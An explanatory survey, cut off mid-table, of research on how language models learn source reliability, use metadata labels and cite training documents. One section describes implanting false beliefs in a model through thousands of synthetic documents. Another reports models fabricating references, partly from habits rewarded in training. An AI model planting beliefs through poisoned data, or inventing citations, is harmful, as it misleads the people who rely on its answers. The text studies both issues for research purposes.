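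Reliability in this sense means agreement with the rest of the training text, which is only a proxy for how often a source's claims are true. The proxy fails where the rest of the text is wrong. For example, a website that repeats a popular myth would look more reliable than one that corrects it.

Researchers have used small invented datasets to test whether models learn more from sources that proved reliable. Their experiments concern three abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model has trained on a register and a forum post that give different opening years for a bridge.

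- The model may recall what each source said. If someone asks which year the register gives, it answers correctly.
- It may answer as the more reliable source would. If someone asks when the bridge opened, it gives the register's year, because the register agreed with other documents about other bridges.
- It may internalize new claims more when they come from the more reliable source. After further training on a new register entry and a new forum post, about two other bridges, it makes more use of the register entry when someone asks a related question, such as whether a traveller could have walked across in 1880.

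A model could have one of these abilities without the others. It might store both years equally well and favor the register's only when it answers. Or it might learn less from the forum during training and still be unable to name the source of any date.

### Answering as the more reliable source would

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn which of two sources to follow. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. One outlet might report that a chatbot answers in German, and the other that it answers in French.

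For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions that named no outlet, each matching one of the two reports. These descriptions were the evidence about which outlet to believe. The researchers set the reliability of TechNews by varying the share of them that matched its reports, and the rest matched BusinessNews. They trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on all of this text, then asked it what the other 20 chatbots did. For those 20, the training data contained only the two conflicting reports. The researchers repeated the training five times at each level of reliability.

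| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

In the bottom row, neither outlet was better than the other. The 60 percent there is 12 out of 20 chatbots, which could easily happen by chance.

In the 75 percent row, a model that divided its answers in proportion to the evidence would have followed TechNews three times out of four, but GPT-3 did so 92 percent of the time. That is close to following TechNews on every question, which is a sensible way to get the most answers right. But each TechNews answer would still have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and nothing in the answer would indicate that risk.

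These figures don't establish that GPT-3 learned less from BusinessNews. The reports on the 20 test chatbots were in the same training run as the evidence about reliability, so the model may have stored both outlets' descriptions and learned that unlabelled descriptions usually match TechNews. The test was also easy, because the model only had to repeat a description. Berglund and colleagues ran some early experiments in which the model had to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, but the results were inconclusive.

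### Learning more from a tag with a good record

To test whether a source's record changes later learning, researchers have to establish the record before introducing new claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) did this with two stages of training in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and they call it implicit because nobody designed the training to produce it.

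They started with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and the 4,000 most popular people in a database of famous people. For each person they wrote six questions with answers, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced each name in the questions with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Separate training texts, called definitions, each linked an alias to a name. Every definition began with a tag, another random string that represented a source.

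The table follows both tags through the two stages. The string "zumkol" is invented, and the other entries follow examples in the paper.

| | Reliable tag, "qwerty" | Unreliable tag, "zumkol" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, first stage | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | zumkol abc Socrates |
| Question and answer, first stage | What did xyz do? Queen | What was the nationality of abc? United Kingdom |
| Definition, second stage | qwerty bgn Darwin | zumkol qwe Curie |
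| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer if the model internalized the definition | Scientist | Scientist |

In the first stage, the model trained on the definition of xyz and, in separate texts, on five of the six questions about xyz. If the model connected xyz with Cleopatra, it could predict "Queen" more easily, so its loss fell. Connecting abc with Socrates raised its loss, because the answers about abc described somebody else. Each tag covered 1,000 people, and the definitions under "qwerty" always fitted the answers, while those under "zumkol" never did.

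The researchers then asked the held-back sixth question about each alias. The model answered more accurately for aliases with a reliable definition than for 400 people with no definition. Its accuracy was slightly lower for aliases with an unreliable definition than for people with none, so it had learned something even from definitions that made its training predictions worse.

In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people, 320 under each tag, and this time every definition was correct. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for making more use of one tag than the other, so any difference had to come from the first stage. The researchers then asked all six questions about every new alias, and the model answered more accurately about aliases such as bgn than about aliases such as qwe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference, measured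 over 20 repetitions, as small but significant. Each repetition used new aliases and tags and a new division of the people, so the particular strings can't explain the difference.

The model's training loss was essentially the same for definitions under both tags, so it could predict "zumkol qwe Curie" about as well as "qwerty bgn Darwin". But it made less use of the definitions under the unreliable tag when answering other questions. Testing only whether the model could complete its training sentences would not have revealed this difference.

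The researchers also asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. Accuracy was lower overall on this task, but the gap between the tags was wider. Another 320 people in the second stage had definitions under a third tag that was new to the model, and it named these people more accurately than those under the reliable tag. If the model had learned to favour a proven source over an unknown one, accuracy for the new tag should have fallen between the other two. When the researchers combined both stages into one run, accuracy was higher for the reliable tag than for the new one. They are unsure why the results differed. The experiment is good evidence that models learn less from a source with a bad record, but weaker evidence that they learn more from one with a good record.

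Real sources are rarely right or wrong every time, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was correct. The model treated the tags alike when they predicted nothing, and more differently as they became more informative. When the tags were accurate 95 percent of the time, the model internalized the occasional false definition under the reliable tag more than the occasional true one under the unreliable tag, even though its training questions contradicted the false definition and supported the true one. Favoring the more reliable source would be a good policy on average, but it would also carry over that source's mistakes, such as two digits swapped by the register's clerk.

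### Where the effect appears and where it fails

In the Pythia family, the gap first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This is partly because detecting a false definition requires background knowledge, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The trend gives some reason to expect a stronger effect in today's far larger models, though it covers only a narrow range of sizes.

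The gap also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models, in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and in a second dataset about films and books. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as another success, but they are much more hesitant in their appendix. Its accuracy fell during one version of the training, and they saw no effect on the film and book questions in the two-stage version. They also found a weak but statistically clear gap in a tiny language model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and another in an image classifier. The effect therefore does not depend on a model having read about which publications are trustworthy.

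The gap between the tags depended on word order. It appeared when the alias came before the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". When the name came first, the model answered poorly and the naming test showed no gap. This fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". To answer a question about xyz, the model has to recall what followed xyz in training. If Cleopatra came before xyz, the model learned the connection in the wrong direction and can't use the claim, however reliable the source.

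When the researchers placed the definition in the prompt, directly before the question, the model learned to rely on reliable definitions and ignore the others. This result is about how models weigh sources they can read in the prompt, which is a separate ability from learning more from reliable sources during training.

### Possible explanations

One explanation concerns the direction of the weight changes. Training on a definition moves the weights by a small step, $-\eta\nabla L_{\text{def}}$, in the notation of the first section. The same step also changes the loss on a question about the alias, approximately as follows:

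$$L_{\text{question}}(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{def}}) \approx L_{\text{question}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{question}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{def}}$$

The product at the end is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. A step that makes "qwerty bgn Darwin" more probable then also makes "Scientist" a more probable answer about bgn. If the gradients are unrelated, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at answering questions about bgn.

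Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how well the gradients aligned. For $n$ aliases with $k$ questions each, they took the average over every pair of a definition and one of its questions:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\cos\left(\nabla L_{\text{def},i},\;\nabla L_{\text{question},ij}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. The measurements come from the first stage and use aliases held back for the second. Alignment was higher under the reliable tag even before the model had trained on any of those aliases' definitions.

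This confirms that the tag alone can change what a new definition will teach the model. Aligned gradients don't explain much, though, because they are nearly the same thing as the effect. The harder question is why the first stage aligned them. The researchers suspect small batches, since earlier work suggests that these favour weights at which different examples have similar gradients. The gap shrank as they enlarged the batches, and it almost vanished when one batch held nearly the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy on everything else also dropped, so batch size may have affected the gap only indirectly.

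Another possible explanation is that the model stores definitions under the two tags slightly differently and learns during the first stage to retrieve the useful ones. It would then store each new definition in the same way as earlier ones with the same tag, and draw on it as much as it draws on them.

If so, the model might look up an alias's tag as it answers and use the definition only if the tag is good. To test this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict which tag had introduced an alias while the model processed a question about that alias. With the usual order of tag, alias and name, the probe did no better than guessing. It couldn't even tell whether the alias had a definition. So the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers, although a more complex probe might find what this one missed.

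The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, an order that trained the model to predict the tag from the alias. The same asymmetry might affect ordinary documents, where a byline or publisher's name usually comes before the claims. A source's record may therefore influence what a model learns without leaving a trace the model could use to recall the source.

A model's weights can retain some information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights on six similar datasets about famous people under aliases, one dataset after another. A simple probe could tell aliases in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including aliases not used to train the probe. With some extra training, the model could report the stage at which it had met an alias about 80 percent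 of the time. Even after 30 further passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probe was still about 63 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50. This trace reflects roughly how recently and how much the model trained on something, but not who made a claim or whether they were usually right.

Another interpretation of the tag experiment is that the model learns in the first stage that "qwerty" means something like "it is true that" and "zumkol" means "it is false that", and then treats "zumkol qwe Curie" as a denial. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a related account of both this experiment and the TechNews one, in which the model infers the hypothesis about each source's reliability that best explains the rest of the training data.

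Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the description in terms of meaning insightful, but they doubt that it would have let them predict the result. One of their checks also counts somewhat against it. They skipped the first stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. As expected, the model named the person behind an alias more accurately after "is". But the "is" definitions gave no advantage on questions about the person's life, such as their country, so a plain English denial affected those answers less than a meaningless string that had marked unreliable definitions.

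### Separating useful text from useless text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how much useful knowledge a model stores when most of its training text is of no use. They generated biographies of invented people, each with facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models from scratch on them. They measured the result as a capacity ratio:

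$$R = \frac{\text{bits of knowledge stored}}{\text{number of weights in the model}}$$

A model stored about 2 bits per weight when its training data repeated each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit per weight when it repeated each fact 100 times. One bit is the information in a random choice between two equally likely answers.

The researchers then diluted the useful biographies so that they made up only an eighth of the training text. The other seven-eighths came from biographies of 100 million other invented people. These looked just like the useful ones, but there were so many people that each appeared less than once on average, and the model learned practically nothing about them. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, so training took eight times as long.

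The capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of up to 20. With the largest drop, a model with 100 million weights might store 5 million bits about the useful people instead of 100 million. More exposures restored most of the lost capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li then added one special token to the start of every useful biography. They gave the model no indication of what the token meant. The table compares the loss of capacity with and without the token, relative to training with 100 exposures and no junk.

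| Exposures to each useful biography | Loss with junk, no marker | Loss with junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times | 2 times |
| 300 | 3 times | None |
| 600 | 1.5 times | |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times | |

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" compares adding a special token to useful text with writing "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia, and concludes that models can detect on their own which web domains are rich in knowledge. Some developers have since added such labels to training text to speed up pretraining. The experiment was narrower than the paper's conclusion, because a single token separated all the useful text from all the junk, whereas a real training set covers a vast number of domains, many of which mix good pages with bad.

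The experiment also reveals little about which of two conflicting claims a model would trust and give as its answer, because it measured how much the model stores. The model never had to choose between conflicting claims. The junk described different people from the useful biographies, so no invented person had one birthday in the marked text and another in the unmarked text.

Repetition made a biography useful. The junk biographies were as accurate about their invented people as the useful ones were about theirs, but they appeared too rarely for the model to learn them. When the junk came from only 1,000 people, so that the same facts recurred, it did no harm. The marker therefore signaled which text was worth storing because it would appear again. By that standard, a false date that a site repeats a hundred times is more useful than a careful register entry that appears once.

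### Tests on newer models

Pythia and GPT-3 are far weaker than current models, and nobody appears to have repeated the two-stage tag experiment in published work on anything larger than the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. The closest later test gives less reason to expect a strong effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 documents in many formats, mixed them with as many ordinary web pages, and continued training the model on the mixture.

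They then checked whether the apparent credibility of the documents mattered. Another model, Claude, revised the documents in one of four ways:

- It replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones.
- It replaced them with invented but believable ones.
- It removed affiliations and other marks of credibility altogether.
- It replaced technical language with everyday words.

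Changing or removing the people and institutions in the documents did not clearly affect how far the model adopted the false claim. Rewriting the documents in everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made them more generic, so Slocum and colleagues could not isolate the cause. How consistent the documents were with each other and how directly they stated the claim mattered much more.

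The test differs from the tag experiment in ways that could hide an effect. All the documents agreed with one another, so the model had no reason to weigh one source against another. False beliefs also typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so by 40,000, repetition might have made even a poor source as convincing as a good one. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because on the harder tests belief was still growing with the number of documents. The test is also closer to real life in one respect, because Llama 3.3 could have learned from its enormous amount of earlier training that some institutions are more reliable than others. The names of those institutions still made no visible difference.

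Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested a much more explicit signal on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The training documents made false claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. In one version of the data, each document had strongly worded notices before and after it saying that its contents were untrue. Over four sets of documents, the trained model identified the claims as fictional 22, 0, 1 and 12 percent of the time with the notices, and 22, 30, 1 and 7 percent of the time without them.

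The warnings therefore had no consistent benefit, even though any reader would understand them. Penman suggests that the notices may have been too short compared with the documents. The tag experiment points to another possibility, because disregarding the unreliable tag there helped the model predict a thousand people's answers. If heeding a warning does not help the model predict anything else in the training data, training does little to teach the model to heed it.

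Penman's own remedy leaves the text unchanged and trains a set of small networks to edit each weight change, so that the model answers as it would if its prompt had said the claims were fictional. After training through this editor on documents with no warnings, the model identified the claims as fictional in 76 to 94 percent of answers. A second version taught the model to attribute the claims to a safety evaluation by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the model resisted them in 90 to 99 percent of answers. A model of this size can evidently store a claim together with information about its status. However, someone must first decide which documents to pass through the editor, so the method preserves a person's judgement of a source but does not help the model form its own.

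## Writing the source beside the text in training data

Penman's notices warned that a document was false. A more neutral approach is to write the source at the top of each training document and let the model learn what difference it makes. This takes almost no extra work, because many web collections already store the address of every page. Researchers call this metadata conditioning, a term that also covers adding descriptions of a document's quality.

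Researchers hope for three different benefits from such labels, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another:

- Labels may make training more efficient, so that a model reaches a given level of skill with less text.
- Labels may let a user steer the model towards the style or content of a chosen source.
- Labels may let the model state which source a fact came from.

### What a model learns from labelled text

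Ordinary training fits $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. Metadata conditioning fits $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of the text given its label $c$. The loss keeps the form it had in the first section, except that the model now reads the label before it makes any prediction:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The sum usually covers only the document, so training does not reward the model for predicting the label itself.

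Suppose the bridge register and the forum disagree about the Tarnbeck footbridge, and the forum supplies four-fifths of the text about it. The probabilities below are invented.

| | "1887" | "1878" | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Forum | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Both, without labels | 42% | 58% | |

If nothing else in the text distinguishes the two sources, a model trained without labels can at best learn the bottom row, where 1878 is the more likely year. A model trained with labels can learn the two upper rows separately. When a prompt begins with the register's address, this model gives 1887 a probability of 90 percent, however many posts the forum contains. The forum's posts affect only its predictions of the forum's text.

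A model trained without source labels can still tell some sources apart by how they are written. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge the sources they are given, argues that models trained without metadata have to separate sources mainly by superficial features of style. Style doesn't help if a forum user pastes the register's sentence and adds nothing, but a label would still distinguish the two copies.

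### CTRL, and which source a text resembles

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on text that began with control codes such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror". Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the "Horror" code and a four-star product review under "Reviews".

For one large collection of web pages, the researchers used each page's address as its code, and the model also responded to addresses they made up. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote about Obama and Cameron when the address contained the year 2014, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018. When the address contained a date in September 2007, the model wrote a convincing CNN report of a meeting between Bush and Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

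Since CTRL had learned how probable a text is under each code, Keskar and colleagues could also run the calculation backwards, using Bayes' rule to score which source a text resembles:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\,p(c')}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the prior, the probability of each source before anyone looks at the text. For the sentence that gives 1887 for the footbridge, the register's score with equal priors is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. If the priors follow each source's share of the text, the forum scores higher, at 57 percent, although it usually gives the other year. Keskar and colleagues also found that large collections dominated the ranking, so they chose equal priors.

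The method ranked Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, first for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet. It did worse on disputed claims, giving "Global warming is a lie" and "Global warming is a real phenomenon" the same two top sources, a Reddit forum for simple explanations and Reddit's science forum. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" moved a forum for unpopular opinions to the top. Keskar and colleagues warn that these scores do not measure truth. The scores also do not record where a sentence came from, because the formula ranks sources even for a sentence nobody has written before.

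### Reaching the same score with less text

CTRL's labels were meant to control the model's output. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels also make a model better at ordinary tasks. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training, then uses plain text for the last 10 percent, called the cooldown.

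A MeCo model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training on the same amount of text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less text. One point of accuracy corresponds to that much text because scores rise slowly at this stage of training. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment, but they also found gains at other model sizes, up to 8 billion weights, and on two other collections of web text.

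Replacing every domain name with a random string gave the same average of 56.7, so the gain didn't depend on the publisher's name or reputation. Marking which documents came from the same domain was enough, just as a meaningless token was enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiment. Labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", helped less.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, later trained models with 1.5 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A model trained with full web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels giving a quality score or a topic did not help. Their run of MeCo also did no better than ordinary training, and they suggested that differences in data, model and test software might explain this.

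Six months later, a group with two of the same researchers reported that quality scores do help. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used the same data and model size but tried finer labels:

| Label before each document | Number of different labels | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 |
| Full web address | Very many | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded to 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | 46.6 |
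| Quality score, two digits | About 25 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | Unlimited | 47.3 |
| The same five new tokens on every document | 1 | 47.1 |

The two findings are compatible because the scores came from the same classifier and only the rounding differed. FineWeb-Edu had already discarded every page that scored below 3 after rounding, so the earlier labels sorted the remaining pages into only three groups. When the labels gave scores to two digits, the model trained with them also needed only 60 billion tokens to match a model given 100 billion tokens of ordinary training.

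Fan and colleagues' conclusion that labels have to be fine-grained is plausible, but the table only partly supports it. The fixed list had 576 combinations of topic and format, far more than the 25 or so quality scores, and it didn't help. The five new tokens were the same on every document, so they carried no information about any of them, yet they recovered part of the gain. The researchers found that the model's attention to these tokens differed between good and poor documents, which suggests that it had learned to sort documents by quality without a label. The differences are also small, and the figures for rounded scores match those in the earlier paper exactly, so they probably come from a single run.

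Adding quality scores to web addresses produced no further gain by the end of training. The addresses contain more than a source. The domain name alone gave an average of 47.2, and the rest of the address alone gave 46.9. The rest of the address often works like a headline, so the model can copy words from it that are about to appear in the text.

A quality score is an even weaker indicator of source reliability. It comes from a classifier trained to predict another language model's ratings of how educational a page is, so a clear, well-organised page about the footbridge would probably score well even if it gave the wrong year.

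### When the label is missing

People rarely type a web address before a question, so a model trained on labelled documents also has to work without labels. When Gao and colleagues labelled every training document and skipped the cooldown, the model's average score without a label was 50.3, more than five points below ordinary training. Mixing in 10 percent of unlabelled documents throughout training raised the average to 56.4, nearly as high as with the cooldown.

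Without a label, a model has to average over the sources that the prompt might have come from:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, c)$$

A long prompt may reveal the source through its style and subject, so that one term dominates the sum, but a short prompt reveals little. If someone asks only when the Tarnbeck footbridge opened, even a model that has learned the register's and the forum's answers separately may again rank 1878 first, as in the bottom row of the first table.

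*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined this with artificial languages. Five choices between two sets of rules gave 32 possible grammars, and the labels revealed none, one, three or all five choices. Fan and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that labelled training helped when the prompt was long enough to reveal the grammar and could do harm when it was short. Their own model trained with web addresses behaved similarly. It scored 47.8 against 46.7 for ordinary training when each question followed five worked examples, but only 46.9 against 46.7 without examples.

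### Labels in a large released model

The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model that uses 11 billion of its 196 billion weights for each token. Every training example began with a readable label giving its type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

For roughly the first 3.8 trillion of about 17.6 trillion tokens, the loss covered the label as well as the text. It then had two parts:

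$$-\log p(c, x) = -\log p(c) - \log p(x \mid c)$$

The first part rewards the model for predicting the label, and the second for predicting the text once it has read the label. StepFun then masked the loss on the labels, which removed the first part. The model still read every label, but its errors in predicting them no longer changed the weights. The company hypothesized that the model had by then learned to use the labels, so training could focus on the text. Gao and colleagues had masked the labels from the start, because training on them slightly lowered scores in early tests.

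Neither choice teaches a model to infer a source from the text, since the label comes first. Labels are evidently practical at this scale, but StepFun's account of them includes no comparison with a model trained without them, so how much they contributed to the finished model is unknown.

### Steering towards a chosen source

The evidence for steering is broader. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before the questions in a commonsense test. Their MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Across all ten benchmarks, addresses chosen to suit each test, many of them invented, raised the MeCo model's average by only half a point and barely changed an ordinary model's. A Wikipedia address also made both models' writing less toxic, especially the MeCo model's.

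Steering could matter for credibility if naming a reliable source made answers more accurate. Li, Cai and Shen (2026) tested this in *KoCo* using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. Their training labels described each document's source, its type of content and how long its information was likely to stay valid.

| Label before the question | TruthfulQA score |
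|---|---|
| Personal post on X, opinion, short-lived | 34.75 |
| 4chan, opinion, short-lived | 35.07 |
| Reddit, discussion, short-lived | 35.35 |
| None | 36.61 |
| Official documentation, instructional, long-term | 37.89 |
| Official FAQ, instructional, long-term | 40.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned which kinds of source are factually reliable. The order of the scores fits that conclusion, but the social media and official labels differed in all three parts. The researchers did not compare an unreliable source with a reliable one while keeping the rest of the label the same. An official FAQ also answers questions directly, which might help on a test made of questions. When the researchers left the source out of the training labels, the model's average over ten benchmarks fell only from 53.48 to 53.43.

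Fan and colleagues showed how steering can go wrong. They strengthened a label's effect with a factor $\gamma$:

$$p_\gamma(x) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, and at $\gamma = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary labelled prediction. With $\gamma = 2$ and the register's label, the probability of 1887 in the footbridge example rises from 90 to 99 percent, although the register is no more certain than before. Fan and colleagues caution that the results are no longer faithful probabilities. With a fashion blog as the label and the same $\gamma$, their model generated the claim that Julius Caesar was assassinated because of his taste in makeup. With the address of a medical news site, it generated the claim that insulin and X-rays were discovered in Paris, rather than in Toronto and Würzburg. The address gave the text a medical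 subject and tone but did not make it accurate.

Labels have a clearer use when the sources are all correct but describe different places. For example, the school year starts in different months in different countries, so a model needs the country to answer correctly. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with and without labels for web address, country and continent. They asked the models 1,700 questions that did not name a country, each under two different country labels. They counted a switch when the model's preferences moved towards the locally correct answer under both labels.

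| Weights in the model | Trained without labels, label in the prompt | Trained with labels, label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Without a label in the prompt, the rate was zero by design, because both versions of the question were then identical. Naming the country in the prompt caused most of the switching, and it worked even for models that had never trained on labels. Labelled training added about two to three percentage points. In a separate test of how well models predicted news text, the web address alone worked nearly as well as all three labels together. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training data, predictions for its news got worse with or without labels.

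### Naming the source of a stored fact

None of these experiments tests whether a model can say where it learned a fact. In steering, the user gives the model a source and the model produces the content. Naming a source requires the reverse, going from a fact, such as a year, to the register it came from.

The Bayes calculation in CTRL infers a source from a text, but it only compares how well the text fits each candidate. If the model assigns 1887 a probability of 90 percent for both the register and the forum, the calculation scores them equally, even if the forum copied the register. It must also score every candidate separately, which is easy for a few dozen codes but takes a lot of computation for millions of websites.

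One experiment in *Beyond URLs* trained models to predict labels. The researchers put the label after the document and counted it in the loss, so the model had to predict it from the text. A model trained this way on two-digit quality scores predicted them very accurately, but it had the whole document as input, and the classifier had produced the score from that same text. When someone asks about the footbridge, the model has no document to use.

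Putting the label first may make a source harder to name. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a probe could recover the tag only when the tag came after the alias. Researchers who want a model to cite its training documents from memory have tried placing an identifier after the text, so that the model learns to go from a fact to its source.

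## Citing a training document from memory

In intrinsic citation, a model uses only its weights to name the training document that supports an answer. A model with this ability could answer a question about the Tarnbeck footbridge with "1887" and the identifier of the register entry, without running a search or having any document in its prompt.

A reader could easily mistake other citations for ones recalled from a training document. A chatbot with a search tool cites pages that the tool has just placed in its prompt. Without a search tool, a chatbot can still write a plausible reference because it has learned what references look like from the huge number of reference lists in its training text.

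Even a citation to a retrieved page can misstate where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful only if the page also influenced the claim. They replaced a value in the retrieved pages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it was answering from its weights. In the four larger models they tested, 89 to 100 percent of such answers carried a citation, although the edited pages no longer contained the value. The same distinction matters for citations from memory, since a model can name a document that supports its answer without storing any connection between the two.

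### Invented references

When people ask a model for a source without giving it a search tool, it often cites a paper that does not exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. The models invented a paper in 55.4 percent of 24,518 responses. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 percent, partly because it declined 52.1 percent of the requests. When it answered, it invented a paper 21.3 percent of the time.

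The task was hard. In 50 of the passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published fake, so there was no original to recall. Fabrication rates also depend on how much freedom the model has. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which GPT-4 invented only 18 percent of its references, but it was writing short literature reviews and could choose which papers to cite.

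Models that cited a real paper often got its details wrong. When the title was real and the identifier worked, the journal was correct 97.1 percent of the time, but the list of authors was correct only 51.7 percent. Typically the first author was right and the co-authors were invented. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every field right in 54.6 percent of its responses. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so some of the accurate references may have been irrelevant.

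These errors are what one would expect if a model recalls a reference in the same way as any other fact. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the results from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, whose sizes are public, they fitted this formula:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19\right)$$

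Here $P$ is the number of weights in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a topic with a million works, the formula gives 0.25 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with a thousand works, it gives 0.08 and 0.51. The fit accounts for about 60 percent of the variation, so training methods and other differences matter too.

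The best performer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. At the other extreme, a Llama model with 1 billion weights gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book by Robert Dahl with different years.

Smaller models mostly recalled famous papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion weights and 806 for the version with 405 billion. A famous paper appears in thousands of other papers' reference lists, so a model can give a perfect reference to a paper that was never in its training data. It can learn the reference from those lists and the finding from another source.

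*EconCausal* (2025) tested whether nineteen models could name the paper behind each of 68 findings in economics and finance, given the setting, cause and outcome. Closed models gave the title, an author and the journal correctly 22.7 percent of the time on average, and open models 0.6 percent. Models that could name the paper were not consistently better at predicting whether the effect was positive or negative. With only 68 findings, the test could have missed a weak connection, but the result suggests that models often store a finding without a usable record of who reported it.

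Newer models may also be more likely to cite when they have no sources to consult. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that, without internet access, the 2026 versions of three open model families cited far more than the 2025 versions and produced more fake references as a result. The paper suggests that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep this habit when the tools are gone. If this conjecture is right, the number of references in an answer is little indication of whether the model has any sources for it.

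### Source-aware training

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to link facts to identifiers for the documents that contain them. They generated 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people. Their sample document has eight sentences about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", joins the first three letters of each surname, with the surnames in random order.

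The researchers compared several positions for the identifier. The table uses two sentences from the sample document.

| Position of the identifier | Training text |
|---|---|
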